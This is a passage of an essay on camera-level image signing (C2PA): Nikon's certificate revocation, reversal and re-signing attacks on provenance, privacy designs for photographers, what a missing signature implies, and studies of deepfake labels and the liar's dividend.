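The remedy after a breach is to revoke certificates. Nikon confirmed its fault on 4 September 2025, suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. The flaw was in the camera's software, so Nikon could not fix it by withdrawing one photographer's certificate, and nothing in a signature distinguished a genuine picture from a combined one. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, Nikon told users, including those who had done nothing wrong, that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance.

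Even this may not have been enough. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that a complete solution would also require changes to the tools that check signatures. A tool that doesn't look up revocations would continue to accept the faulty signatures. Photographers may also not learn of a revocation, because according to Nikon's manual, a camera that hasn't connected to the company's cloud service since the revocation still displays its certificate as valid. A photographer who works for a week without a connection could come home with pictures that nobody can verify.

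Apple could limit the damage from a single cracked phone by revoking its sensor. Revocation would help much less if every sensor shared a flaw, and Apple might then face the same choice as Nikon. One of Schneier's readers worried that somebody could have a journalist's phone declared compromised to discredit the evidence on it. Revocation doesn't show that a picture is false, but many viewers would probably take it that way, so a fair revocation procedure matters as much as the cryptography.

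### Attacks that reverse the signals

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make authentic content look synthetic, or synthetic content look authentic.

One such attack starts with a genuine photograph. The attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change, such as filling in a patch of sky, and the tool correctly signs a manifest recording that AI modified the picture. If a platform reduces this record to an "AI" label, viewers dismiss the whole photograph. The attacker doesn't have to forge a watermark or steal a key, because every statement in the file is true. The same thing can happen by accident, since some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising it.

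Young and colleagues propose showing viewers which part of the picture changed, next to a small copy of the original, so they can see that the edit affected the sky and not the bribe. This works only if the platform keeps those details and people look at them, and someone scrolling through a feed may see only the label. The photographer has a stronger reply if the camera signed the original, because anyone can compare the two versions. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real picture is fake. The signature also helps when someone generates an AI lookalike of a real photograph, gets a detector to correctly identify the lookalike as AI-generated, and cites the result as evidence against the original. The protection fails if the person who holds the original is afraid to show it.

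In the reverse deception, an attacker passes off an AI-made picture as a photograph. The attacker removes the picture's manifest and watermark, then signs it again with a manifest stating that a camera captured it. This requires a trusted certificate, which the attacker might steal from a poorly protected device. Once the theft is known, a verification tool with current information can reject the signature. Until then, Young and colleagues concede, even a tool that checks carefully may present the fake as a camera capture. They recommend that tools show how well protected the signing device was, though a warning about security levels will mean little to most people. Apple's system makes this attack harder, because its servers require signed readings from a known sensor instead of accepting a statement that a camera took the picture.

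### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

If an attacker signs an AI-made picture with a misleading manifest but forgets to remove its watermark, the manifest and the watermark contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* tested this with 500 AI-made pictures carrying Meta's 256-bit Pixel Seal watermark. The researchers signed one copy of each picture with a manifest disclosing that AI made it, and another with a manifest that recorded only an ordinary edit, which the C2PA specification allows. They submitted an example to a public checking site, which described the honest copy as AI-generated and the misleading copy as edited by a person. The site didn't check for a watermark, and its only warning was that it didn't recognise the researchers' home-made certificate.

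The remedy is to run both checks and compare the results. The researchers did this on 3,500 files, seven versions each of 500 pictures, and classified every file correctly. Of these files, 2,000 had a misleading manifest, including 1,500 whose pictures the researchers had first compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. At least 90% of the watermark's bits survived in every case, above the detection threshold of 75%. An unmarked picture would reach that threshold far less than once in a trillion tries if its bits matched at random.

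Those results are weaker than a perfect score suggests, because the researchers used only one watermark and controlled both the signing and the checking. They also did not test authentic photographs with camera signatures, the pictures a newspaper would most want the check not to flag. An honest photographer's AI touch-up could produce the same contradiction if the editing program failed to record it. A file with this contradiction should therefore go to a person for review rather than be declared fake.

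Removing the watermark defeats the check. Bulychev and colleagues found that adding a second watermark reduced detection of Pixel Seal to nearly zero, and nothing would then contradict a misleading manifest. The joint check is still worth adding because both tools already exist and many forgers are careless. The researchers also want signing programs to look for a watermark before issuing a manifest, which would catch some of these files earlier.

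### Privacy for the person behind the camera

A signature that helps viewers trust a photograph can also help a government find the photographer. Suppose a camera always signs with the same key, and its owner posts holiday pictures under their real name and a picture of police violence anonymously. Anyone who compares the signatures can see that the same camera took all of these pictures, which links the anonymous one to the owner's name.

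Giving many cameras the same key would make it harder to tell who took a picture, but it would also make a breach much more damaging. If 10,000 cameras share a key and each has taken 200 pictures, one theft casts doubt on 2 million pictures, compared with 200 if each camera has its own key. As a compromise, Kherraz proposes giving each camera a set of keys and having it choose one at random for each picture. This makes it harder to link a photographer's pictures, but doesn't prevent it. With 100 keys, a photographer who publishes 13 pictures has a better than even chance that two of them share a key, and someone could sort 1,000 pictures into about 100 groups of ten. If one picture in a group identified the photographer, the rest of that group could be traced to them too.

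*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) compares designs that go further. Paquin, who also worked on the Microsoft study, distinguishes whether viewers can link pictures to each other from whether the authority that issued a certificate can recognise it. People often confuse these two questions. The Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for each picture, so viewers can't link the pictures, but the issuer still could.

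Two other designs prevent both. With BBS signatures, a photographer receives one credential and derives a fresh proof from it for each picture, revealing only chosen facts such as membership of a news agency. With a zero-knowledge proof, the camera signs normally, and software then replaces the identifying parts of the certificate with a mathematical proof that the certificate was valid and came from a trusted authority. Paquin built prototypes of both designs. The BBS design needs a change to the C2PA standard, and existing tools can't check files anonymised with the zero-knowledge design.

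| Design | Can viewers link pictures? | Can the issuer trace them? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key per camera | Yes | Yes | Exposes the photographer's signed work as a group |
| One key for many cameras | Only to the group of cameras | Only to the group of cameras | One theft affects them all |
| A set of keys per camera | Some of them | Yes | Linking gets easier as pictures accumulate |
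| A new certificate per picture | No | Yes | More certificates to issue |
| Apple Reference Image | No | Yes, through a private record | Depends on Apple |
| BBS signatures or zero-knowledge proofs | No | No | Current C2PA tools can't check them |

Schneier writes in his introduction that Apple's system can verify that several pictures came from the same iPhone. One reader pointed out that, according to Apple's paper, outside observers cannot do this. That protection applies only after Apple has developed the picture. Another reader quoted Apple's guidance that an undeveloped file may contain the phone's serial number and the whole frame, even if the photographer had zoomed in. A source who sends a newspaper the undeveloped file could therefore reveal which phone took the picture and what was outside the zoomed view.

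If a photographer blurs a protester's face in the ordinary photograph, the reference image still shows the face, so publishing that image as proof would expose the protester. Paquin mentions VerITAS, a prototype from Stanford researchers, as a cryptographic approach to redacting or modifying signed media.

In July 2026 Gregory's organisation, WITNESS, launched a report on how governments might abuse provenance systems, drawing on the experience of journalists, human rights defenders and filmmakers. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* focuses more on law and governance than on weak cryptography. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* reports WITNESS's warning that a government could require people to attach their identities to content. None of the designs above prevents this, because a photographer can have an excellent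 anonymous credential and still live in a country where publishing without a name is illegal.

WITNESS also points out that checking a picture can create a record of who looked at it. This can happen when a viewer's software recovers a stripped manifest, because it has to ask a database about that picture. Apple avoids the problem for revocation checks by keeping the revocation lists on viewers' own devices, and C2PA systems could do the same without waiting for new cryptography.

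Privacy and revocation are harder to reconcile. To withdraw all the pictures from a cracked camera, somebody has to know which pictures it took. Apple can do this because it keeps a private record, but a court or government with access to that record could also learn which pictures came from one phone. Paquin describes news agencies that would rather not be able to identify their photographers, so that nobody can force them to. A design that fully satisfied these agencies would make it much harder to withdraw the fakes from one cracked camera without affecting everyone else's pictures.

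### Whether the new ground favours the defender

Better image generators make AI images harder to detect, but they don't help anyone forge a signature, so progress in AI doesn't weaken signing the way it weakens detection. Attackers can still target the sensor, keys or software, or put something deceptive in front of the lens.

Kherraz cites Blu-ray players as a precedent for hardware keys. Their makers need a licence, and the licensing authority can revoke the players' keys. Unmitigated Risk's *Challenges in Digital Content Authentication and the Persistent Battle Against Fakes* instead cites DVDs, where people extracted the keys from devices just to watch films on the equipment they preferred. A foreign power trying to sway an election would have a stronger motive to extract keys from cameras, and more money to do it. Neither comparison fits exactly, because revoking a key does not undo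 the copying of a film but can still discredit a fake photograph, at least among people who check it again.

The defender has some advantages. Few companies make sensors, each sensor can have its own key, and an attacker has to obtain and compromise physical equipment, and may have to start again after each revocation. That should make large-scale forgery much harder than stripping watermarks, which software can do thousands of times a day.

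An attacker who needs only one picture is in a better position, because any approved device will do and the attacker can choose the weakest. If a trust list covered 100 camera models, and each had a 2% chance per year of a flaw like Nikon's, the chance of at least one such flaw in a year would be about 87%. Apple's closed system gives attackers fewer devices to choose from but makes everyone depend on one company. Revocation also starts only after somebody notices that a signed picture is false, and the signature makes people less likely to check. Horshack published the Nikon flaw, but an intelligence service would have kept it secret.

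Signing at the sensor probably helps defend against people who produce fakes in bulk or have only software to work with. It also makes it harder for a state to plant one important picture, but it doesn't provide much certainty against such an attacker. Until camera makers can reliably recognise a photograph of a screen, the easiest way to get a fake signed by even the best-protected sensor will be to display it on a screen and photograph it.

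## What a missing signature tells a viewer

A forger who can't trick a camera into signing a fake can post it unsigned. Signing therefore protects viewers from fakes only if they trust unsigned material less than signed material. How much less they should trust it depends mainly on how many honest people sign.

### How much doubt is justified

Take all the content that people present as real. Let a be the share of it that is authentic, s the share of authentic content that carries an accepted signature, and f the share of fakes that carry one. (An AI image whose manifest openly records that AI made it isn't a fake in this sense.) Authentic unsigned items then make up a(1 − s) of the total, and unsigned fakes make up (1 − a)(1 − f). So the chance that an unsigned item is authentic is:

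P(authentic | unsigned) = a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + (1 − a)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 90% of content is authentic and 1% of fakes have an accepted signature. Out of 1,000 items, 900 are authentic and 99 are unsigned fakes. If honest people sign 5% of what they publish, 855 authentic items are also unsigned. An unsigned item then has an 855 in 954 chance of being authentic, or about 90%, which is what a viewer would have assumed without checking for a signature. If honest people sign 95%, only 45 authentic items are unsigned, and the chance falls to 45 in 144, or about 31%.

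| Authentic content that is signed | Unsigned authentic items per 1,000 | Unsigned fakes per 1,000 | Chance that an unsigned item is authentic | Chance that a signed item is authentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 99 | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 450 | 99 | 82% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 180 | 99 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 45 | 99 | 31% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 99.9% |

Under these assumptions, an unsigned item is more likely to be fake than authentic only once honest people sign about 89% of their content. Below that, treating unsigned items as suspect does more harm than good for most purposes. At 5% adoption, a viewer who rejects everything unsigned catches 99 of the 100 fakes but also rejects 855 of the 900 authentic items, a 95% false positive rate. IPTC's crawls found signatures on 0.22% of news images, so a viewer who followed this rule today would reject nearly every news photograph.

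Signing is useful to the signer long before viewers can infer anything from a missing signature. Even at 5% adoption, a signature raises the probability that an item is authentic from 90% to 98%.

The relevant share also includes only pictures that still have a signature when they reach the viewer. If honest people sign 95% of their pictures but a platform strips 90% of the manifests, the chance that an unsigned picture on that platform is authentic rises back to about 89%.

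### Averages and particular sources

An average of 95% can include groups with very different signing rates. Suppose that 850 of the 900 authentic items come from people whose cameras sign everything, and the other 50 come from people with old phones, who sign only 5 of them. The average is still 95%, but all 45 authentic items that a strict viewer rejects come from people with old phones. The false positive rate is 90% for that group and zero for everyone else.

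An unsigned clip that seems to come from an old phone is harder to judge. If 10% of such clips are fake, as in the whole pool, the clip has an 89% chance of being authentic. If every forger poses as a bystander with an old phone, the chance is 31%. Forgers have good reason to do this, because nobody expects an old phone to sign its clips.

The opposite case is more encouraging. If a news agency signs 99% of its photographs, an unsigned picture with that agency's name on it has only about an 8% chance of being authentic, again assuming that 10% of the pictures credited to the agency are fake. An agency could create this expectation on its own, without waiting for the rest of the world to sign, as long as its signatures survive the trip to the reader. (It wouldn't have helped with the Basu clip, whose broadcaster doesn't seem to exist.)

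### The argument that honest people will all sign

According to a well-known economic argument, adoption will approach 100% without any law. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller may leave the label vague or blank but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

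CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the same logic for many sellers. The seller with the best news discloses it, so buyers infer that any silent seller has less than the best news. The seller with the second-best news then discloses too, and so on. Milgrom proved a version for a salesman and a buyer in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

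The argument needs all of these premises:

- The sender knows how good the goods are, and the audience knows that the sender knows.
- Disclosure costs next to nothing, both to make and to check.
- The sender can stay silent or be vague, but can't get away with lying.
- The sender always gains when the audience thinks better of the goods.
- The audience works out what silence implies and acts on it.

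The argument is short because a picture is either authentic or fake. If signing takes no money or effort, an honest photographer will sign to avoid even slight doubt. Once every honest photographer signs, s is 1, and the formula puts the probability that an unsigned picture is authentic at zero.

### Where the premises fail for pictures

Signing requires a recent camera, and a publisher also needs a certificate and a website that preserves manifests. The benefit of signing depends on how many other people sign. At 5% adoption, a signature raises the chance that a picture is authentic by about 8 percentage points, and at 95% adoption by nearly 70. A photographer who finds signing a nuisance may reasonably skip it while few others sign, and that alone could stall adoption. Phones that sign by default, such as the Pixel 10, remove much of this problem for their owners.

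Many people also have nothing to disclose. Milgrom notes that the result assumes a buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." For a picture the equivalent is "my phone had no way of signing this", and a viewer usually can't check that. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, builds on earlier models in which some sellers have no information and can't prove it. If p is the share of sellers who have information and G is the share of those who hide it, then the share of silent sellers who are hiding nothing is:

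(1 − p) / (1 − p + pG)

If 60% of sellers have information and a quarter of them hide it, 73% of the silent sellers have nothing to disclose. Buyers can't assume that a silent seller has bad news, so sellers who do have bad news can hide among those with no information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, likewise found that disclosure stays partial when investors can't tell ignorance from concealment. Similarly, forgers can hide among people whose phones are too old to sign photos.

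Someone whose camera can sign photos may not know about the feature, and an iPhone owner who photographs an explosion from a window is unlikely to switch to Apple's Reference mode first.

The assumption that a sender always gains from being believed is wrong for witnesses whom a signature could expose. CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses a related exception, in which a sender isn't sure what the audience prefers and silence is the safest choice. A missing signature may then mean that the witness was afraid, and honest witnesses are about as likely to be afraid as anyone else.

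Footage that wasn't signed when it was shot, such as the Syrian footage of 2011, can never be given a capture-time signature. An archive can sign its copy today, but that signature proves only that the archive had the file today. According to Unmitigated Risk, some photographers still prefer antique Leica cameras, so even among professionals, adoption of signing cameras will never reach 100%. A sensible viewer would be much less likely to expect a signature on a picture dated 2011 than on one dated 2031.

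### How people react to silence

Even where every other premise holds, audiences don't draw the conclusion that the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on what it concealed. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, so they had reason to expect withholding to work. Social media users get very little of this feedback, since they seldom find out whether an unsigned clip they believed was real.

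The closest test of signed media is Feng and colleagues' *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023). Participants rated posts first in an ordinary Twitter-style feed, then in one with C2PA-style icons they could click to see an item's history. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, a later paper by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, summarizes the results: the icons helped people spot deceptive content but also lowered their trust in credible sources. Because every participant saw the ordinary feed first, some of the change may reflect practice or suspicion aroused by the questions.

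There is more evidence about AI labels. A missing AI label means the opposite of a missing signature, so if a platform labels AI images, an unlabelled image should look slightly more authentic. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six real and six made or altered with AI. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much.

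That is a small reaction to fairly strong evidence. Six of the nine unlabelled posts were real, so someone who knew how the experiment worked should have raised their estimate that an unlabelled post was authentic from 50% to 67%. But the participants didn't know how complete the labelling was, and neither do users of real platforms. *It Works When It Works* suggests another reason why average effects are small. It found that labels elsewhere made unlabelled AI images seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical in general, and the two reactions nearly cancelled out.

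Some people read too much into a missing label. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, paired true and false claims with real and AI-made images. Their survey covered over 1,300 people in the US and Europe, according to CISPA, a German research institute. Participants treated the labels as a guide to whether the claim was true. They believed true claims less when these appeared with a labelled AI image, and were more easily misled by false claims next to real, unlabelled photographs. Viewers could easily make the same mistake with signatures and take a signed photograph as proof of its caption.

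On a platform that shows both AI labels and camera signatures, viewers have to interpret a missing label and a missing signature in opposite ways. An ordinary holiday photograph has no AI label, which is mildly reassuring, and no signature, which would be worrying if most people signed their photographs. I see little in these experiments to suggest that viewers will work this out without help.

### Who pays when expectations change

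WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), based on 21 interviews with developers, researchers and practitioners, describes who signing apps are likely to leave out. Some people have old phones, poor connections or unreliable GPS, or don't speak English. Some use modified phones, whose integrity a signing app can't guarantee. Others carry a cheap disposable phone for safety, forget to open the right app under stress, or don't realise they are filming something important. The most contested footage often comes from people in these circumstances.

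In one of the report's examples, from the US, a company called Amber was building authentication into police body cameras. An officer's video of a confrontation with a protester would come with technical proof of authenticity, while the protester's own video would not. A court or newsroom that gave extra weight to that proof would favour the officer regardless of who was telling the truth.

Signing can also help people whom others are quick to disbelieve. Muhammad Najem, a 15-year-old in Syria, had been accused of lying about his location. He recorded an appeal to the US president with Truepic, an app that verifies where and when a video was shot, and linked to the verification page. Al Jazeera and other large outlets then carried the video. But Yemeni rights advocates who used Tella, a similar app, turned off its data collection because they feared the data would reveal where they were.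 Whatever the privacy settings, users are also in danger if soldiers at a checkpoint search their phones and find the app.

WITNESS calls the wider danger a "ratchet effect", in which a new technology raises the standard of proof for people who can't safely meet it. Under the formula, when adoption rises from 95% to 99%, the chance that an unsigned item is authentic falls from 31% to 8%. Each improvement in access to signing therefore gives viewers more reason to doubt the people who still can't sign, even though those people have done nothing differently.

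Small publishers face a milder version of the problem. WITNESS expected news outlets to face pressure to authenticate everything they publish, including material from strangers, and expected smaller organisations to struggle to keep up. They could lose readers who wrongly doubt their material. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-made. Demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality were about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the image was AI-made, even when it was real. The researchers attribute the drop to that belief, but they didn't assign beliefs at random, so people who already disliked the outlet may also have been more likely to suspect its photograph.

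### The digital divide and proposed answers

WITNESS's *Tomorrow's great digital divide* (2025) argues that the internet will remain split between content with verifiable provenance and content without it, partly because of open-source AI tools that bypass disclosure rules and the huge stock of older media. WITNESS warns that evidence of human rights violations could fail in legal proceedings only because it lacks cryptographic data. It therefore wants people to treat provenance as one sign of authenticity among several, and says content without it "should not be automatically discredited or undermined". Young and colleagues share the concern and call for research on displays and media literacy so that authentic media without provenance keeps its credibility.

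This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of signing, which works against fakes only if unsigned material loses some credibility. At today's level of adoption there is no real conflict, because a missing signature is hardly evidence of anything. If nearly everyone signed, some doubt would be justified, and telling viewers to ignore it would help forgers. A defensible response to that doubt is to check the clip. Suppose an unsigned clip starts with a 31% chance of being authentic, and a fact-checker matches its buildings and shadows to the claimed place and time. If authentic footage is ten times as likely as a fake to pass that test, the chance rises to about 82%. The clip regains credibility only because somebody had the time and skill to check it, and most clips from places like Yemen won't be checked this way.

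Hamilton and Okeowo (2025) want more of this work to happen in the communities that record the evidence. They argue that verification tools built and run by experts in rich countries can weaken those communities' access and their say over their own accounts. They describe WITNESS-supported work with Rohingya people that developed local skills and treated local people as the experts.

Anonymous signing would help people who have the right equipment but fear exposure. WITNESS says provenance should record how someone made a picture but not who made it. Apple's shared signature fits that principle, but only new, expensive iPhones have it. It doesn't help people with old phones, and the ratchet effect could eventually leave them worse off.

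WITNESS (2019) also suggested a kind of escrow. The public would see basic verification details, or just a notice that more data exists, and anyone who wanted the rest would have to ask the photographer, who could refuse. The photographer could then decide case by case whom to trust, and might share the data with a court but not with a local police force. This protection depends on whether the company holding the data keeps it secure and resists legal demands for it.

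The remaining option is for a trusted organisation to vouch for the picture. A witness sends the original file to a newsroom, whose staff check it by other means and publish it under the newsroom's signature. The witness needs no special phone and can stay anonymous to the public, though not always to the newsroom. The signature then means that the newsroom vouches for the picture, which is arguably what readers want to know.

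There is some evidence that readers respond to provenance information. Trattner and colleagues showed 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway previews of news articles, with varying amounts of provenance information under the photographs. The fullest version explained how the outlet had verified the picture. Provenance information made the images seem more credible and increased trust in the outlets. The articles were mostly neutral finance stories with no AI-made images, so the study shows that the labels reassure people, but not whether they would help anyone reject a fake or accept a stranger's footage of a massacre.

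Vouching is also slow. The organisation behind eyeWitness to Atrocities, an app for documenting serious crimes, often works with local groups it trusts, and building that trust can take up to a year. A newsroom can check a single clip faster, but it has to choose which clips to examine, and it will favour stories its audience already follows. Someone who posts from an old phone in a town no foreign editor has heard of may wait a long time for anyone to vouch for the footage.

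## Habits and rules for content nobody can check

When a newsroom vouches for a stranger's clip, readers can judge the newsroom's credibility as well as the file. One proposed norm extends this to every recording, treating it like a written statement that is only as credible as the person vouching for it. Viewers can then judge a recording without examining pixels or reading a watermark, by asking who says the event happened, how they would know, and what they stand to lose if the claim is false.

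The norm works well for the Basu clip because nobody could find the broadcaster named on screen. It works less well for the Cyprus video, which came from a false persona. A viewer who applied the norm strictly would have ignored the video, even though the government did not deny that it was authentic. Much of the video's credibility came from how the people in it responded. A looser norm could take such responses into account, but it would give people in damaging recordings a reason to call the recordings fake.

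### What recordings add to testimony

The philosopher Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that society would lose a great deal if recordings became just another kind of testimony. People can rely on each other's word partly because liars risk exposure, and recordings increase that risk. Sometimes a recording corrects a lie directly. Richard Nixon denied any part in the Watergate cover-up for months, until a tape emerged in 1974 of him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Recordings also have an indirect effect, which is more common and, Rini thinks, more important. People describe public events more carefully when they know someone may have filmed what happened.

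Rini's main fear is therefore a series of public disputes in which somebody plausibly dismisses a recording, rather than people believing fakes. Viewers would eventually stop treating any recording as close to seeing the event for themselves. A recording could then no longer settle a disagreement between witnesses, because it would count only as one more piece of testimony. When Photoshop made photographs doubtful, people could still ask for video. "It's not clear to me that there's a ledge after this one," Rini told Axios in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019).

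Don Fallis describes the damage as a matter of degree in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). Fallis uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information about an event to the extent that it changes the event's probability. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe, and that a real bribe would be caught on video half the time. If a convincing fake would appear in only 0.1% of cases without a bribe, seeing such a video raises the probability of a bribe to about 98%. If deepfakes increase that 0.1% to 5%, the same video raises it to only 53%, and the video's information about the bribe falls from 3.3 bits to 2.4.

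Even the weaker video is useful evidence, since it raises the viewer's confidence from 10% to 53%. The viewer can regain much of the lost confidence by considering the source, because the false-video rate for a careful newspaper may still be close to 0.1%. *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, a reply to Fallis, argues that the overall threat may be negligible even if false positives rise.

Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that viewers never relied on the camera alone. On this view, a news photograph is trustworthy because photographers and editors follow rules and punish colleagues who break them, just as a thermometer is trustworthy because people design, check and maintain it properly. Deepfakes make the photographic practice less reliable, but it was never perfect.

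Much of Habgood-Coote's argument is historical. In 1869, the New York World reacted to faked spirit photographs by asking who could trust a photograph anymore. After the Paris Commune of 1871, Eugène Appert sold montages of its supposed atrocities, with dates and the names of the people shown. Newspapers of the period routinely altered pictures, and an editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898 that everybody faked. Trust in press photographs grew later, as news photographers built a professional identity around accuracy and "faker" became an insult. Habgood-Coote concludes that the remedy for deepfakes lies at least as much in such norms as in better detectors.

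The history supports the claim that rules for how people behave can make recordings trustworthy. But those rules took hold among photographers who had employers and reputations to lose, and someone posting anonymously risks neither. Habgood-Coote was also reassured by how clumsy most deepfakes were in 2023, but it is no longer safe to assume that they are.

Professional norms can't easily replace video that disproves a denial, as in Rini's example from 2016. Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and said no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two videos, from different angles, that showed it. A campaign in the same position today could call both videos fake. Judging recordings by who vouches for them will probably preserve much of the authority of press photography, but it does far less for an unknown person whose only evidence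 against a powerful one is a phone video. Rini notes that such videos, including recordings of police brutality against Black Americans, have helped marginalised people confront a disbelieving public.

### Whether calling a real recording fake works

The liar's dividend was only a prediction when Chesney and Citron named it. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants saw a report of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then saw no reply from the politician, while others saw a reply, written by the researchers, that falsely called the report misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

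Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. Two of the experiments compared written reports with videos of the same scandals. The table gives the change in support compared with no reply, in standard deviations.

| Reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
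| Blames opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 | Not significant | +0.14 |

False denials of written reports had an effect large enough to matter in an election. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of participants who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false denial. False denials of video were much less effective.

Some of that difference may come from the wording. The reply to a written report was that the story was false, whereas the reply to a video was the bolder claim that somebody had made a deepfake. The one positive result for video came just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was probably high. By then, the share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the second.

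The dividend may not depend on AI, or even on deceiving anyone. Schiff and colleagues found that claims of misinformation worked better than an apology and at least as well as a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to issue. The claims didn't consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some participants may have wanted a reason to stay loyal. They also didn't generally reduce trust in the media. A further experiment showed that a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

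A newer experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words. The researchers told participants to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they rated the politicians about 4.2 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology.

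The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an apology, unlike silence, confirms the accusation. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only about a sixth of the gap (0.20 of 1.22 points) came from participants becoming more likely to think the video was fake. Much of the rest may have arisen because apologizing meant admitting to being drunk at work. Still, the false claim made people more suspicious of a genuine video, and the researchers ran the experiment in early 2024, before the best current video generators existed. An experiment with today's public that compares a deepfake claim with both silence and a plain denial would be much more informative.

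Public figures already use the tactic. In September 2025 a reporter asked President Trump about footage of someone throwing things out of a White House window. Trump said it was probably AI, although his press team had indicated that the video was real. According to AM 920 The Answer's *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so*, Trump added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

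The same kind of doubt can hurt the person in the video. In March 2026, during the Iran war, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces them to a mixture of real news, out-of-context videos, fake images and accusations that Israel was using AI. One post pointing to an apparent sixth finger in a video of Netanyahu drew nearly five million views, according to Al-Monitor's *What's real anymore?* (2026). Forensic researchers explained the finger as a trick of the light. Netanyahu then posted a clip from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands, but the speculation continued. According to the Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?*, one detection tool rated that clip 96.9% AI-generated, while others gave the opposite result.

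Netanyahu could readily appear in public, yet a new recording of him still didn't settle the matter. Alberto Fittarelli, quoted in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026), called verifying everything "incredibly exhausting" and said that not everyone has the means to do it. Signing could help, though unevenly. In the model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, widespread signing removes the liar's dividend for signed recordings but increases it for unsigned ones.

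### What warnings and labels change

The evidence so far mostly suggests that teaching people about deepfakes makes them more doubtful rather than better judges. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study of 897 Canadian adults, found that telling people what generative AI can do made news less believable to them. In two other online experiments, information about political deepfakes made people disbelieve real and manipulated videos alike, without improving their ability to tell the two apart.

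A label or provenance icon on a particular item is more precise than a general warning, though in earlier experiments both had side effects, such as making unlabelled images look more authentic or lowering trust in credible sources. AI labels also have little effect on how persuasive an argument is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read messages about public policies that carried an AI label, a human-author label or no label. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could be due to chance. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports that the messages shifted views by almost 10 points and that most of the roughly 1,500 participants believed the labels. Participants weren't necessarily showing poor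 judgement, since an argument for paying student athletes is no weaker because AI wrote it.

A fake confession is worthless as evidence once the viewer knows it is fake. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, that used deepfakes such as a person appearing to confess to a crime. The videos continued to influence viewers despite explicit warnings that they were fake. A labelling rule can therefore leave an innocent person under suspicion even if every fake is labelled and viewers notice every label.

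Fact-checks may help more. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested invented sex, corruption and prejudice scandals on 2,085 people. Fake videos substantially damaged politicians' reputations and text-only fakes did not, but journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. Together with Schiff and colleagues' results, this suggests that people still give video more weight than text, which makes a fake video more harmful and a real one harder to deny.

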